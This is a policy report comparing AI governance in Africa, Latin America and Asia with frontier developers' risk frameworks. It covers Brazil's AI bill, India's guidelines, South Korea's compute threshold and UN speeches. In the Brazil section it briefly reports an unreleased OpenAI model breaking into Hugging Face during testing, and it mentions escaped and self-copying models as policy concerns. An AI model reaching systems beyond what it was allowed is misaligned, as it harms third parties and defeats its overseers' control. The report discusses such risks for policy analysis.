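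Kenya is the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, although it has no dedicated institute. Orembo also points to a regulatory sandbox where Kenya's Communications Authority can supervise new AI applications. She adds that Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

### Labour and minerals

African countries mostly buy AI, but they also help produce it. For example, companies have outsourced some data labelling to Kenya and other low-wage countries, where workers tag images or rate a model's answers to produce training data. The African Union's strategy addresses these jobs only indirectly, by listing protections for gig and platform workers among the gaps that national laws may need to fill.

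Governments also worry about losing jobs to AI. Segun and colleagues note that several English-speaking African countries have spent a decade attracting outsourced office work. An industry association counts almost two million digital workers in Kenya, and outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. If a foreign client replaces its call center in Nairobi with a chatbot, Kenya loses the jobs without having bought any AI, and it can't prevent the loss by regulating AI at home. Entry-level jobs appear to be the most exposed, and India and sub-Saharan Africa will supply about two-thirds of the world's new workers in the coming years.

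The other contribution is minerals. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt, of which her country is the largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, connected Africa's minerals to its claim to a role in writing the rules for AI, and called for more beneficiation, the processing of minerals at home before export. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected these statements in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*.

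Lamola's argument about processing is somewhat persuasive. A country that exports raw ore has much less leverage over chip buyers than the Netherlands has through its lithography machines, because the refining and manufacturing happen elsewhere. Some of the finished hardware later returns to Africa as waste. Segun and colleagues cite an estimate of 15,000 tons for the Agbogbloshie dump in Accra, though that figure covers electronics in general. Only 11 African countries had a national law or policy on electronic waste.

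### Disagreement at the United Nations

African governments took different positions in New York. On September 24, Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered Nigeria's statement on behalf of President Bola Tinubu. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he told the assembly. He granted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health, education, farming and government.

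Shettima spoke three days after Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders supported at its launch, according to the Norwegian government. His speech may be compatible with Nigeria's strategy, despite the apparent tension between them. The strategy has one of the two highest safety ratings in the study by Iluobe and Selvan, but a government can set up a careful procedure for the AI it uses and still object when richer countries treat risk as a reason to slow the technology down.

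Lamola, who spoke for South Africa the same day, demanded that Africa have a stake in shaping the rules, but did not dispute the need for them. Orembo reports that at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July, a South African speaker had also asked for frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. The Congolese prime minister backed the UN's dialogue and a proposed fund to help countries build AI capacity, and warned that the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide".

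Nigeria and South Africa disagree mostly about how much weight to give danger. Nigeria wants access to the technology and South Africa wants influence over its rules. These aims do not conflict, and both countries could accept strict tests for frontier models if African officials helped design them. They would probably disagree if the tests delayed models that Nigeria wanted to use.

### A safety agenda from African researchers

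Researchers working on Africa have gone further than most African governments in setting out what AI safety would require. The white paper by Segun and colleagues sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and society-wide effects, following the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 scientific review. The risks include extremist groups that use open AI models for propaganda and could use them to hide their identities, as well as more ordinary failures, such as a diagnostic tool that stops working during a power cut.

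The researchers are more direct than the governments about the danger that governments themselves pose. Ugandan police said facial recognition cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the state would use the cameras against its opponents. Activists in Zimbabwe had similar fears about cameras in Bulawayo. The AU's strategy also warns against unlawful surveillance, but its member states would have to enforce that warning against their own police.

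The white paper therefore begins its five-point plan with human rights, especially those of people most exposed to harm. The second point is an African AI safety institute to test local models, study risks in the region and gain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. The third is public education about AI, and the fourth is an early warning system for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages. The fifth is an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

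To show the need for this plan, Segun and colleagues use an index of responsible AI, which found evidence of work on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. Kenya was the only one where government frameworks, government actions and outside groups all contributed. The index covers November 2021 to November 2023, before the AU, Kenya and Nigeria adopted their strategies, so the figure is now probably too low. But the index counted any evidence of activity, and a country can show some activity while being far from able to test a model.

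The institute still seems some way off, since Orembo was arguing for a regional one in July 2026. The forum could start with less money and equipment than the institute, and the AU's strategy already calls for an annual conference on the subject. Segun and colleagues want the forum to negotiate fairer terms and stronger safeguards with global technology companies on behalf of all AU members. A developer might ignore a request from Benin to test its safeguards in Fon, one of the country's main languages, but it would have more to lose by refusing all 55 AU members.

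## What Latin American and Caribbean governments ask for

African governments have mostly written strategies, but several in Latin America have also drafted laws. These drafts tend to be based on the rights of people affected by AI systems. For instance, if software rejected someone's job application, that person could demand an explanation and ask a human to review the decision. Brazil has one of the most detailed of these bills, while Argentina's president rejects the approach.

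### Brazil's risk tiers

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on December 10, 2024. The bill sorts AI systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Shortly before the vote, Eduardo Gomes, the senator in charge of the text, set out the rules article by article in *Complementação de Voto*, though the full Senate could still amend them.

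The top tier, "excessive risk", bans building or using AI to manipulate people into harming themselves or others, to predict from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime, or to produce child sexual abuse material. It also bans live facial recognition in public places, but with broad exceptions. Police could use it to carry out arrest warrants, for example, as long as the use was proportionate and strictly necessary.

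The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. But it exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban would probably exclude most military weapons.

The "high risk" tier covers 12 uses, including hiring, school admissions, medical diagnosis and border control. People affected by these systems can ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it. The company must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before launch, keep the assessment up to date and publish its conclusions, apart from trade secrets. A public body must stop using a high-risk system if it cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks it finds.

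All other systems are subject to lighter requirements, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. Systems that decide who gets an essential service are high-risk, so Orembo's credit-scoring example could fall into either group, depending on whether regulators consider credit essential.

Gomes also relaxed some duties to reduce the burden on business. Companies no longer have to do a preliminary check of which tier a system belongs to, although regulators can reclassify systems. They do not have to provide human oversight if they can prove that it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and if they find an effective alternative.

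The National Data Protection Authority would coordinate enforcement with sector regulators. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, or 2% of a corporate group's revenue in Brazil, and regulators could suspend a system. Judges would shift the burden of proof to the company when a system's workings made it too hard for a victim to prove the case.

### General-purpose models in the bill

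The bill has separate rules for general-purpose and generative AI, which require developers to check these systems for risks before release, including any "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used a set amount of computing. Gomes's text defines the term by a model's potential effects on fundamental rights and sets no computing threshold.

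Before selling a model with systemic risk, the developer must document its tests, record the risks it could not remove and publish a summary of the training data. These duties also apply to free and open-source models. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would presumably count as a systemic risk, since it threatens the right to life. But the text sets no capability threshold at which the developer must withhold the model.

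Another article would require a developer that offers its model through an API to cooperate with the businesses that build on it to reduce risks and protect people's rights. This would help with a problem that the developers' frameworks leave open. If a Brazilian hospital's translation tool ran on a foreign model, the hospital would have a legal basis for asking the developer to help fix the tool.

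The bill largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but some of the dangers that worry developers can arise before release. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test. Testing "in real conditions" must still follow the law, so a regulator might argue that the law applies to a test that reached another company's servers.

The bill's lists of banned and high-risk uses do not mention chemical or biological weapons, or a model that escapes human control. The closest references are in the criteria for adding new high-risk uses, under which regulators may consider whether a system is so opaque that people would struggle to control or supervise it, and whether it could cause widespread harm to cybersecurity. The bill therefore gives regulators some room to address frontier risks but does not require them to do so.

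### A bill waiting for a vote

The Chamber of Deputies, Brazil's lower house, has had the bill since March 2025. In June 2026, its president, Hugo Motta, put off the vote pending an agreement with the Senate, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

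Brazil's AI bill was still before the Chamber on November 5, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026) reported that the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it in October. Brazilian companies and the foreign developers that supply them therefore do not yet have to follow its rules.

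Copyright has taken up much of the debate. The bill would make developers pay rights holders whose work they use to train models. Of the 49 amendments in the last round that Gomes considered, 12 dealt with copyright. Gomes's summaries mention none that asked for tests of dangerous capabilities. At a debate in August 2026, experts and government representatives wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

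Parts of the rights-based approach could become law separately. In June 2026, a Chamber committee approved another bill that would give consumers human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

### Brazil's investment plan

Brazil's government presented a national AI plan in July 2024 with a budget of about 23 billion reais through 2028. Nearly 14 billion was for innovation in business, and almost 6 billion was for infrastructure and development, including a supercomputer that the government hoped would rank among the world's five most powerful. Support for regulation and governance received about 100 million reais, less than half of one percent of the budget.

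Brazil budgets 200 times more for growth than for safety, but a supercomputer costs far more than a team of lawyers, so the ratio is a poor measure of its priorities. A regulator would also need engineers and computing power to check a developer's tests, however, and 100 million reais would not pay for much of either.

### Chile, Peru and Colombia

Chile, Peru and Colombia share many of Brazil's concerns, but their documents differ in legal force.

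| | Main named risks | Legal force | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile: AI bill (2024) | Manipulation, social scoring, intrusive biometrics, and harm to health, safety or rights | Bill; the lower house passed it in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate | Data protection agency |
| Peru: Law 31814 (2023) and its regulation (2025) | Manipulation, mass surveillance, discriminatory scoring, and autonomous lethal systems in civilian settings | Binding, with deadlines that vary by sector | Digital government secretariat, under the prime minister's office |
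| Colombia: national AI policy, CONPES 4144 (2025) | Discrimination, privacy, disinformation and job losses | Plan for government agencies; no new duties for companies | No new regulator |

Peru was the first of the three to pass a law, but the 2023 law was short and mainly promoted the use of AI. A 2025 regulation added the detailed rules, which ban some uses and treat others, such as hiring and credit assessment, as high-risk. Colombia's policy instead gives public agencies about 100 tasks to complete by 2030.

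Peru's ban on autonomous lethal systems, like Brazil's, covers machines that choose their own targets. The developers' frameworks focus more on the risk of a chatbot helping a person make a weapon. None of the three documents sets a capability threshold for that risk, and all three mainly address what people use a system for.

### Regional declarations and the AI index

The region's governments have also tried to agree on common principles. In October 2023, representatives of 20 countries adopted the Santiago Declaration, which draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The declaration calls for AI that respects human rights and reflects the region's cultures and languages, and its principles include safety and human oversight. Ministers adopted further declarations in Cartagena in August 2024 and in Montevideo that October, when they also agreed on a regional roadmap.

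These declarations help governments take a common position in international talks, but a newly elected government can drop that position. None of the declarations binds a company or creates a regulator.

The Latin American AI Index measures countries' practical progress on AI. The UN's economic commission for the region produces it with Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, which also leads work on Latam-GPT, a regional language model. The 2025 edition scored 19 countries on governance, research and adoption, and enabling factors such as infrastructure. Chile came first with about 71 points out of 100, followed by Brazil with 67 and Uruguay with 62.

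According to the index, Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for about 14% of visits to AI services worldwide but only 1.1% of AI investment, although the region produces 6.6% of the world's economic output. As with the African index, a high governance score is weak evidence that a country could test a frontier model.

### Water and electricity for data centers

Governments in the region want data centers for the investment and computing power, but some nearby residents worry about water. One of the best-known disputes began in Uruguay, where Google planned a center in Canelones, near Montevideo. After a researcher went to court for the water-use figures, the environment ministry disclosed that the center would use 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day to cool its servers, about as much as 55,000 people use at home.

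The figures became public in 2023, during a drought so severe that Montevideo's water company mixed salty estuary water into the supply. Google later switched the design to air cooling and went ahead with the project. Air cooling uses less water but generally more electricity, so it can increase the load on the power grid.

Chile had a similar dispute over a Google project in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. In February 2024, an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and told the authorities to consider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer. That September, Google said it would restart the permit process with an air-cooled design.

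Both projects were for general-purpose data centers, which also run services such as search and video, so AI would have accounted for only part of the water use. But the disputes show that local objections can get a large foreign company to change its plans when the company needs a permit and a physical site. A government doesn't have this leverage over a company that only sells access to a model through an API.

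Brazil's politicians are trying to attract data centers while limiting the harm they cause. Gomes rejected a proposal for duty-free zones for AI data centers because cheap imports could hurt Brazilian equipment makers. His text encourages sustainable centers and requires developers of models with systemic risk to reduce their use of energy and other resources. Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that in June 2026 Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the AI bill in the Chamber, asked Congress to prioritize incentives for data centers but wanted to keep them in a separate bill.

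### Elections, children and workers

Brazil's electoral court has regulated AI faster than its Congress has. In 2024 it banned deepfakes in election campaigns and required campaigns to label other AI-made content. Startupi described the court's requirements for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe for companies, even though the general AI law was still pending. The court can act quickly because it writes the rules for each election, but it has no authority over AI in hospitals or banks.

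The AI bill would do less about the systems that select what people see online. An earlier version classed these as high-risk, but Gomes removed them from that category after several senators objected that the wording was too vague and might threaten free expression. Regulators could still add new high-risk uses that endanger elections or the integrity of information.

Gomes added the ban on AI made to produce child sexual abuse material but rejected an amendment that would have classed the large-scale promotion of content to minors as high-risk. A separate 2025 law, often called the digital statute for children and adolescents, fills part of this gap by requiring protections such as age checks and parental controls on online services that minors are likely to use.

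The bill classifies AI used to hire, promote or dismiss people as high-risk, so those affected would have an enforceable right to ask for human review. On job losses, it only requires regulators and the labour ministry to write guidelines for reducing the damage and to encourage training. Gomes rejected amendments that would have explicitly guaranteed human review of dismissals and disciplinary penalties, and another that would have deleted the labour guidelines.

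### Argentina's case against early regulation

On September 23, 2026, President Javier Milei told the UN General Assembly that Argentina would commit not to regulate AI preemptively. He also promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. He said government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", Jahangir and Hendrix reported.

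The promises are partly meant to attract investors. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy announced plans for an Argentine data center project that could be worth up to $25 billion. A country that competes for such projects may worry that investors would respond to strict rules by going elsewhere. Milei's argument is also somewhat persuasive against rules based on predicted harms from products nobody has built yet, since a mistaken rule could block useful products.

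Limited liability is harder to defend on those grounds. If an agent empties a customer's bank account, the harm has already happened, and liability determines who pays for it. "Limited liability" could mean a cap on damages, or only that a company's owners would not be personally liable, which is normal in most countries. A cap would leave some victims with part of the loss and give companies less reason to supervise their agents. Brazil's bill, by contrast, would make it easier for some victims to prove their case.

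Milei and Nigeria's government are both impatient with warnings about AI, but Nigeria's strategy includes a procedure for assessing risks, while Milei objects to regulating before harm occurs.

### Barbados

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and trains no frontier models. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, has called for a "kill switch" for AI and a say for small states. She told the General Assembly on September 24 that every state should have the opportunity to shape the rules because AI will affect them all.

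By this argument, people in Barbados have a claim to a say in how developers prevent disasters because an escaped model or a new pathogen could harm them too. South Africa's foreign minister based part of his country's claim on Africa's minerals, but Mottley's argument also applies to a country with a very small market and no minerals to withhold.

Barbados has sought influence through international bodies. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, it was due to host the second in-person meeting of the UN's scientific panel on AI in November 2026. It also joined Brazil, India, Kenya and others in signing a declaration supporting multilateralism and UN reform. The panel's scientists assess frontier risks, but neither the panel nor the declaration can make a developer in California change a model.

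## What Asian governments ask for

Some Asian governments have frontier developers to regulate. China, for example, can order companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba to change their models. Countries such as Bangladesh and Cambodia mainly import AI. India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore fall between these two groups, and each has a public body that tests AI. Asia has no equivalent of the African Union to write an AI strategy for the whole continent. The closest is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose 11 members do not include China, India, Japan or South Korea.

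### India's six kinds of risk

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Government of India published in November 2025, sort the risks of AI into six categories.

| Category | Examples in the guidelines | Closest match in the developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data | Harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind), in part |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data in a hiring decision | None |
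| Transparency failures | Training on personal data without consent | None |
| Systemic risks | Disruption from market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation | None |
| Loss of control | Disruption of public order and safety | Misalignment |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons | Cyberattacks |

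India shares the developers' concern about cyberattacks and loss of control, but its risk categories don't mention biological or chemical weapons. Unlike the EU and Brazil, India uses "systemic risk" to mean disruption in the supply of AI. This is a natural worry for a country that buys its chips and strongest models abroad.

To prevent loss of control, the committee wanted people to be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points. For systems that act too fast for that, such as high-speed trading programs, the committee suggested automatic circuit breakers. These measures would help a bank or a power company control a system it had installed, but they would help less with a model that escaped during its developer's tests in another country.

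The committee also considered harms that a developer in San Francisco might overlook. For example, software that analyses medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus and so help people evade India's ban on sex selection. The committee recommended reviewing the law on prenatal tests with this in mind.

### From guidelines to a possible law

One of the guidelines' seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution, all else being equal. The committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws, such as those on data protection and crime, already covered many of the risks. It preferred to regulate uses of AI, through bodies such as the central bank, and to start with voluntary commitments that could become compulsory later.

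The Press Information Bureau (2025), the Indian government's press office, wrote in December that India's AI guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This overstates the guidelines' force, because a regulator can act against a high-risk system only if an existing law gives it the power.

Within a year, the Indian government had changed its mind about an AI law. On October 8, 2026, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on AI safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two weeks later he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" and called for legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

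The consultation paper was still delayed on December 6. The ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), which linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. Progress in frontier models can therefore disrupt an importing country's plans, even for a law that is partly about deepfakes. It makes some sense to revise an outdated paper, but a ministry may never publish one if it waits for the models to stop changing.

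India is also trying to reduce its dependence on imports. By August 2025 the government was offering researchers and companies more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates and supporting four start-ups that were building Indian models. That number of chips is modest, since Epoch AI estimates that smugglers alone had brought China the equivalent of about 17 times as many by the end of that year. The committee also saw computing power as a safety measure, because developers and companies need it to run safety evaluations and check that their safeguards work for a very large population.

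India has taken the same message to the UN. In July 2026, Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, argued in Geneva that the Global South had to close its capacity gaps before it could take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). In September, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended each nation's right "to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models, Jahangir and Hendrix reported.

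### The New Delhi summit

International AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in Britain, with a focus on the existential risks of frontier AI. By the latest, the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, the main subject had become AI's real-world impact (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The AI Impact Summit declaration (2026) has seven themes, one of which is security and trust. The others include skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. Under security and trust, the governments recognised the importance of secure AI and of "industry-led voluntary measures", but they did not mention weapons, loss of control or any limit on frontier models. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration's few pages.

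Countries that seldom agree about AI endorsed the declaration, perhaps because it required so little of them. The official list has 89 endorsers, including the United States, China and Russia. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on an Indian government portal, later gave the total as 91. Pakistan, Vietnam and Malaysia are not among the 89. Pakistan's absence may have little to do with its views on AI, since India and Pakistan had fought a brief conflict nine months earlier.

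### What the companies promised in New Delhi

The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies. *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and four Indian developers among the signatories, but no Chinese company.

In the first commitment, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reported that governments could use the data to study AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity. A labour ministry might learn, for instance, which office tasks people already give to chatbots.

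The second commitment is to strengthen evaluations in more languages and local contexts. Abhishek Singh, who leads India's national AI programme, said at another summit session that this is needed because developers mostly evaluate their models in English, while India has 22 official languages (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the commitment the first of its kind but notes that it does not bind the companies.

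Ten months later, there is little public evidence that the commitments have changed what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots, so further such reports would be weak evidence of change. OpenAI had also released IndQA, a test of Indian languages and culture, three months before the summit. The clearest sign of progress would be data on how often a model's safeguards fail in each language.

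Groups outside the companies may do some of that work. At the session where Singh spoke, research groups from India, Brazil and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. They planned five projects for the following year, including multilingual tests, advice for governments that buy AI, and a study of whether existing tools work for doctors. Singh asked how to get the companies to comply with their commitments. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics at the technology company Cognizant, said the difficulty is that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

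### Southeast Asia's voluntary guides

ASEAN's approach is also voluntary. Its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, from February 2024, is advice for organisations that design or use AI. It has seven principles, including fairness, security and accountability, and a method for deciding how closely people should supervise a system. An organisation estimates how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The system can act by itself if both are low, as with a shop's product recommendations, but a person should make the decision if both are high, as with a medical diagnosis.

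A January 2025 supplement on generative AI covers six main risks: mistakes that people believe because the system seems human, false information, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. Nearly all of these are deployment risks, but the supplement also recommends research on safety and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend).

Neither document binds a government or a company. This makes it easier for members as different as Singapore and Laos to agree on them, but a Laotian hospital could not use the guide to make a supplier fix anything.

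### Vietnam, Indonesia and Malaysia

Vietnam went further. Its National Assembly passed the first general AI law in Southeast Asia in December 2025, and the law took effect on March 1, 2026. It divides systems into three tiers:

- **High risk:** systems that could cause significant harm to life, health, legal rights or national security.
- **Medium risk:** systems that could confuse or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI.
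- **Low risk:** everything else.

In Vietnam, suppliers classify their own AI systems and must notify the authorities about those in the top two risk tiers. Systems that were already running in March 2026 have a year to comply, or 18 months if they are used in health, education or finance. Much of the AI that Vietnamese patients, students and bank customers encounter therefore does not have to meet the new rules until September 2027.

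The law's reference to national security could cover an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. In a one-party state, it could also cover criticism of the government, so a strict law does not necessarily mean that officials share the developers' worries.

Indonesia and Malaysia began with ethics guidance. In December 2023, Indonesia's communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics that carries no penalties of its own. Two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and the other on AI ethics, were still awaiting signature at the end of 2025. Malaysia published voluntary national guidelines in September 2024 and opened a National AI Office that December. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, later said an AI bill would be ready by June 2026.

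Neither government had a general AI law in January 2026, but both used existing powers over online content to temporarily block the chatbot Grok that month. These powers suit harms that officials can see, such as sexual deepfakes, but do little to help them find out before a model's release whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

### South Korea, Japan and Singapore

South Korea deals with frontier and everyday risks in the same law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, sets special duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loan decisions. Companies must manage the risks, provide for human oversight and be able to explain the system's results. Orembo's credit-scoring system would probably fall under these rules.

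The act also requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold set by government decree. The Korean threshold is ten times the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

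Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025 and has no fines. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and advise the company responsible. Most of the detail on frontier risk is in the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started as chair of the G7 in 2023. Its code of conduct for developers lists biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves, along with bias and disinformation. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promoted the process at the UN in September 2026 and offered to host an AI summit.

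Singapore has no general AI law. It publishes voluntary frameworks for companies, including one on AI agents from January 2026, and it banned deepfakes of election candidates in 2024. Its safety institute has led joint tests of models in several languages. In 2025 Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research, including how to keep control of very capable systems.

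These three countries are all rich, technically advanced and close to the United States, so it is hard to tell how much each factor explains their broader approach. Wealth helps pay for a testing institute, but India is far poorer and also has one, and its guidelines include loss of control. An American alliance is not enough, because the Philippines and Thailand are treaty allies and have no comparable programme for testing frontier models. It is not necessary either, because Singapore has such a programme and is a close partner without a mutual defence treaty.

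Technical capability seems to best explain the differences in what Asian governments ask for. A government with engineers who build or adapt large models can understand a developer's safety claims and has some means of checking them. However, South Korea also gained influence by hosting the Seoul summit, and Japan by leading the Hiroshima process. These roles may have led them to adopt the concerns of the other governments taking part.

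Their leaders talk about AI's benefits as well as its dangers. At the UN, President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone would benefit from AI in areas such as health care, housing and social security. He also proposed an international hub to prevent any country from being excluded. Countries that import AI, such as Bangladesh, could support most of these proposals.

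### Pakistan and Bangladesh

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, that people should stay in control of how AI systems are built and limit the speed and nature of those systems' future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). His position on frontier models is stronger than anything in India's guidelines or the New Delhi declaration.

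Dar took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, or slow its development so that safeguards can keep up, but he said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of exclusion if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. Since everyone would bear the risks, he did not want the decisions left to "a handful of companies or capitals".

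One way to tell pacing from gatekeeping is by whom a restriction slows down. A limit on training new models applies to the developers themselves, while the American order to suspend two Anthropic models targeted only foreign nationals. Such an order may have a sound security reason, but it is close to what Dar warned about.

Dar also mentioned fake news, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the danger that AI would leave military leaders too little time to think. Pakistan and India both have nuclear weapons, so a false alarm in a crisis could be catastrophic. In November, Pakistan's envoy told the Security Council that nuclear decisions must remain strictly under human control, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026). The developers' frameworks contain little about how armies use AI to decide when to fire a weapon.

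Bangladesh put more weight on access. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman told the General Assembly on September 24 that he did not want the digital divide to become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. Jahangir and Hendrix's summary of his speech includes no warning about the models themselves, but a few lines from one speech are not enough to show that Bangladesh is unconcerned about them.

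### China's offer to importing countries

China presents itself as a supplier that is willing to share. At the Security Council meeting where Dar spoke, it called for shared global governance of AI, while the United States rejected international controls (The News International, 2026, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*). At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Beijing had promoted a package of training and infrastructure for developing countries and sought more influence over global rules (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). Pakistan is a founding member of China's proposed cooperation organisation.

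Part of the appeal is that China does not ask its partners to put regulation first. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". He argued that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy, and that Mongolia was ready to do so with China and others.

China also offers open-weight models. Global Times' *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), a Chinese state media report on a forum in Cairo, quoted speakers from Africa and Latin America who praised these models because local developers could adapt them. It also described a disaster-warning project between an Egypt-based research center and Fudan University in Shanghai. The report is better evidence of the message China wants to send than of what importing countries think of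 it.

Even at that forum, Essam Sharaf, a former prime minister of Egypt, warned that AI could make the Global South more dependent on others for software, data, computing power and knowledge. Open models solve only part of this problem. A ministry in Cairo would still need chips to run the model and someone to supply the next version. It would also have to do its own safety tests if the developer had published few results.

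### Three regions compared with the frontier frameworks

The table compares the main documents from Africa, Latin America and Asia with the risks in the developers' frameworks. Documents from all three regions cover manipulation and cyberattacks, but biological weapons and AI that automates its own research are mostly missing. The Asian documents cover the most risks, largely because of Japan's G7 code and South Korea's law, so the Asian column does not describe a typical Asian importer.

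| Frontier risk | Africa | Latin America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Not on the African Union's list of risks | Not named in Brazil's lists of banned and high-risk uses; its rules on systemic risk might apply | Named in the Hiroshima code; not in India's six categories |
| Cyberattacks | Named in the African Union's chapter on safety and security | In Brazil, a factor in adding new high-risk uses | Named in India's guidelines and the Hiroshima code |
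| Loss of control | The African Union mentions existential risk without explaining it | In Brazil, difficulty of control is a factor in adding new high-risk uses | A separate category in India; the Hiroshima code names self-copying models |
| AI that automates AI research | Not on the African Union's list | Not on Brazil's lists | The Hiroshima code names models that train other models; not in India's six categories |
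| Manipulation and disinformation | Named by the African Union, including in elections | Brazil's bill and Peru's rules ban some manipulative uses | Named in India's guidelines, ASEAN's supplement and Vietnam's law |
| Threshold for extra safeguards on powerful models | None in the African Union's strategy | No capability or computing threshold in Brazil's bill | South Korea sets a computing threshold; India's guidelines set none |

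## Why a model tested as safe can fail where it is imported

Many importing governments worry about some of the same dangers as frontier developers, such as cyberattacks. But even for these shared dangers, a developer's tests may not show that a model is safe in an importing country. The same model can do more damage in a country with weaker hospitals or power grids, and its safeguards may work less well in local languages.

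### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

According to Ireri and colleagues, severe risks arise where a hazard, a vulnerability and exposure meet. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a model that can help someone break into computers. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the hazard do harm, such as a hospital's outdated software. Exposure is how much the hazard can affect, such as the number of patients who depend on that hospital's computers.

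Developers mostly test for the hazard. Suppose a test shows that a model gives attackers only a little help. The developer may reasonably release it in a country where hospitals update their software and keep backups, but in a country where hospitals do neither, the same help could be enough for attackers to shut one down. Repeating the developer's test in the second country would not reveal the problem, because the model would get the same score.

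Safety thresholds can also rest on assumptions about where a model will be used. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, refers to well-defended systems. A model below that threshold could presumably still break into badly defended systems, which an importing country may have many of.

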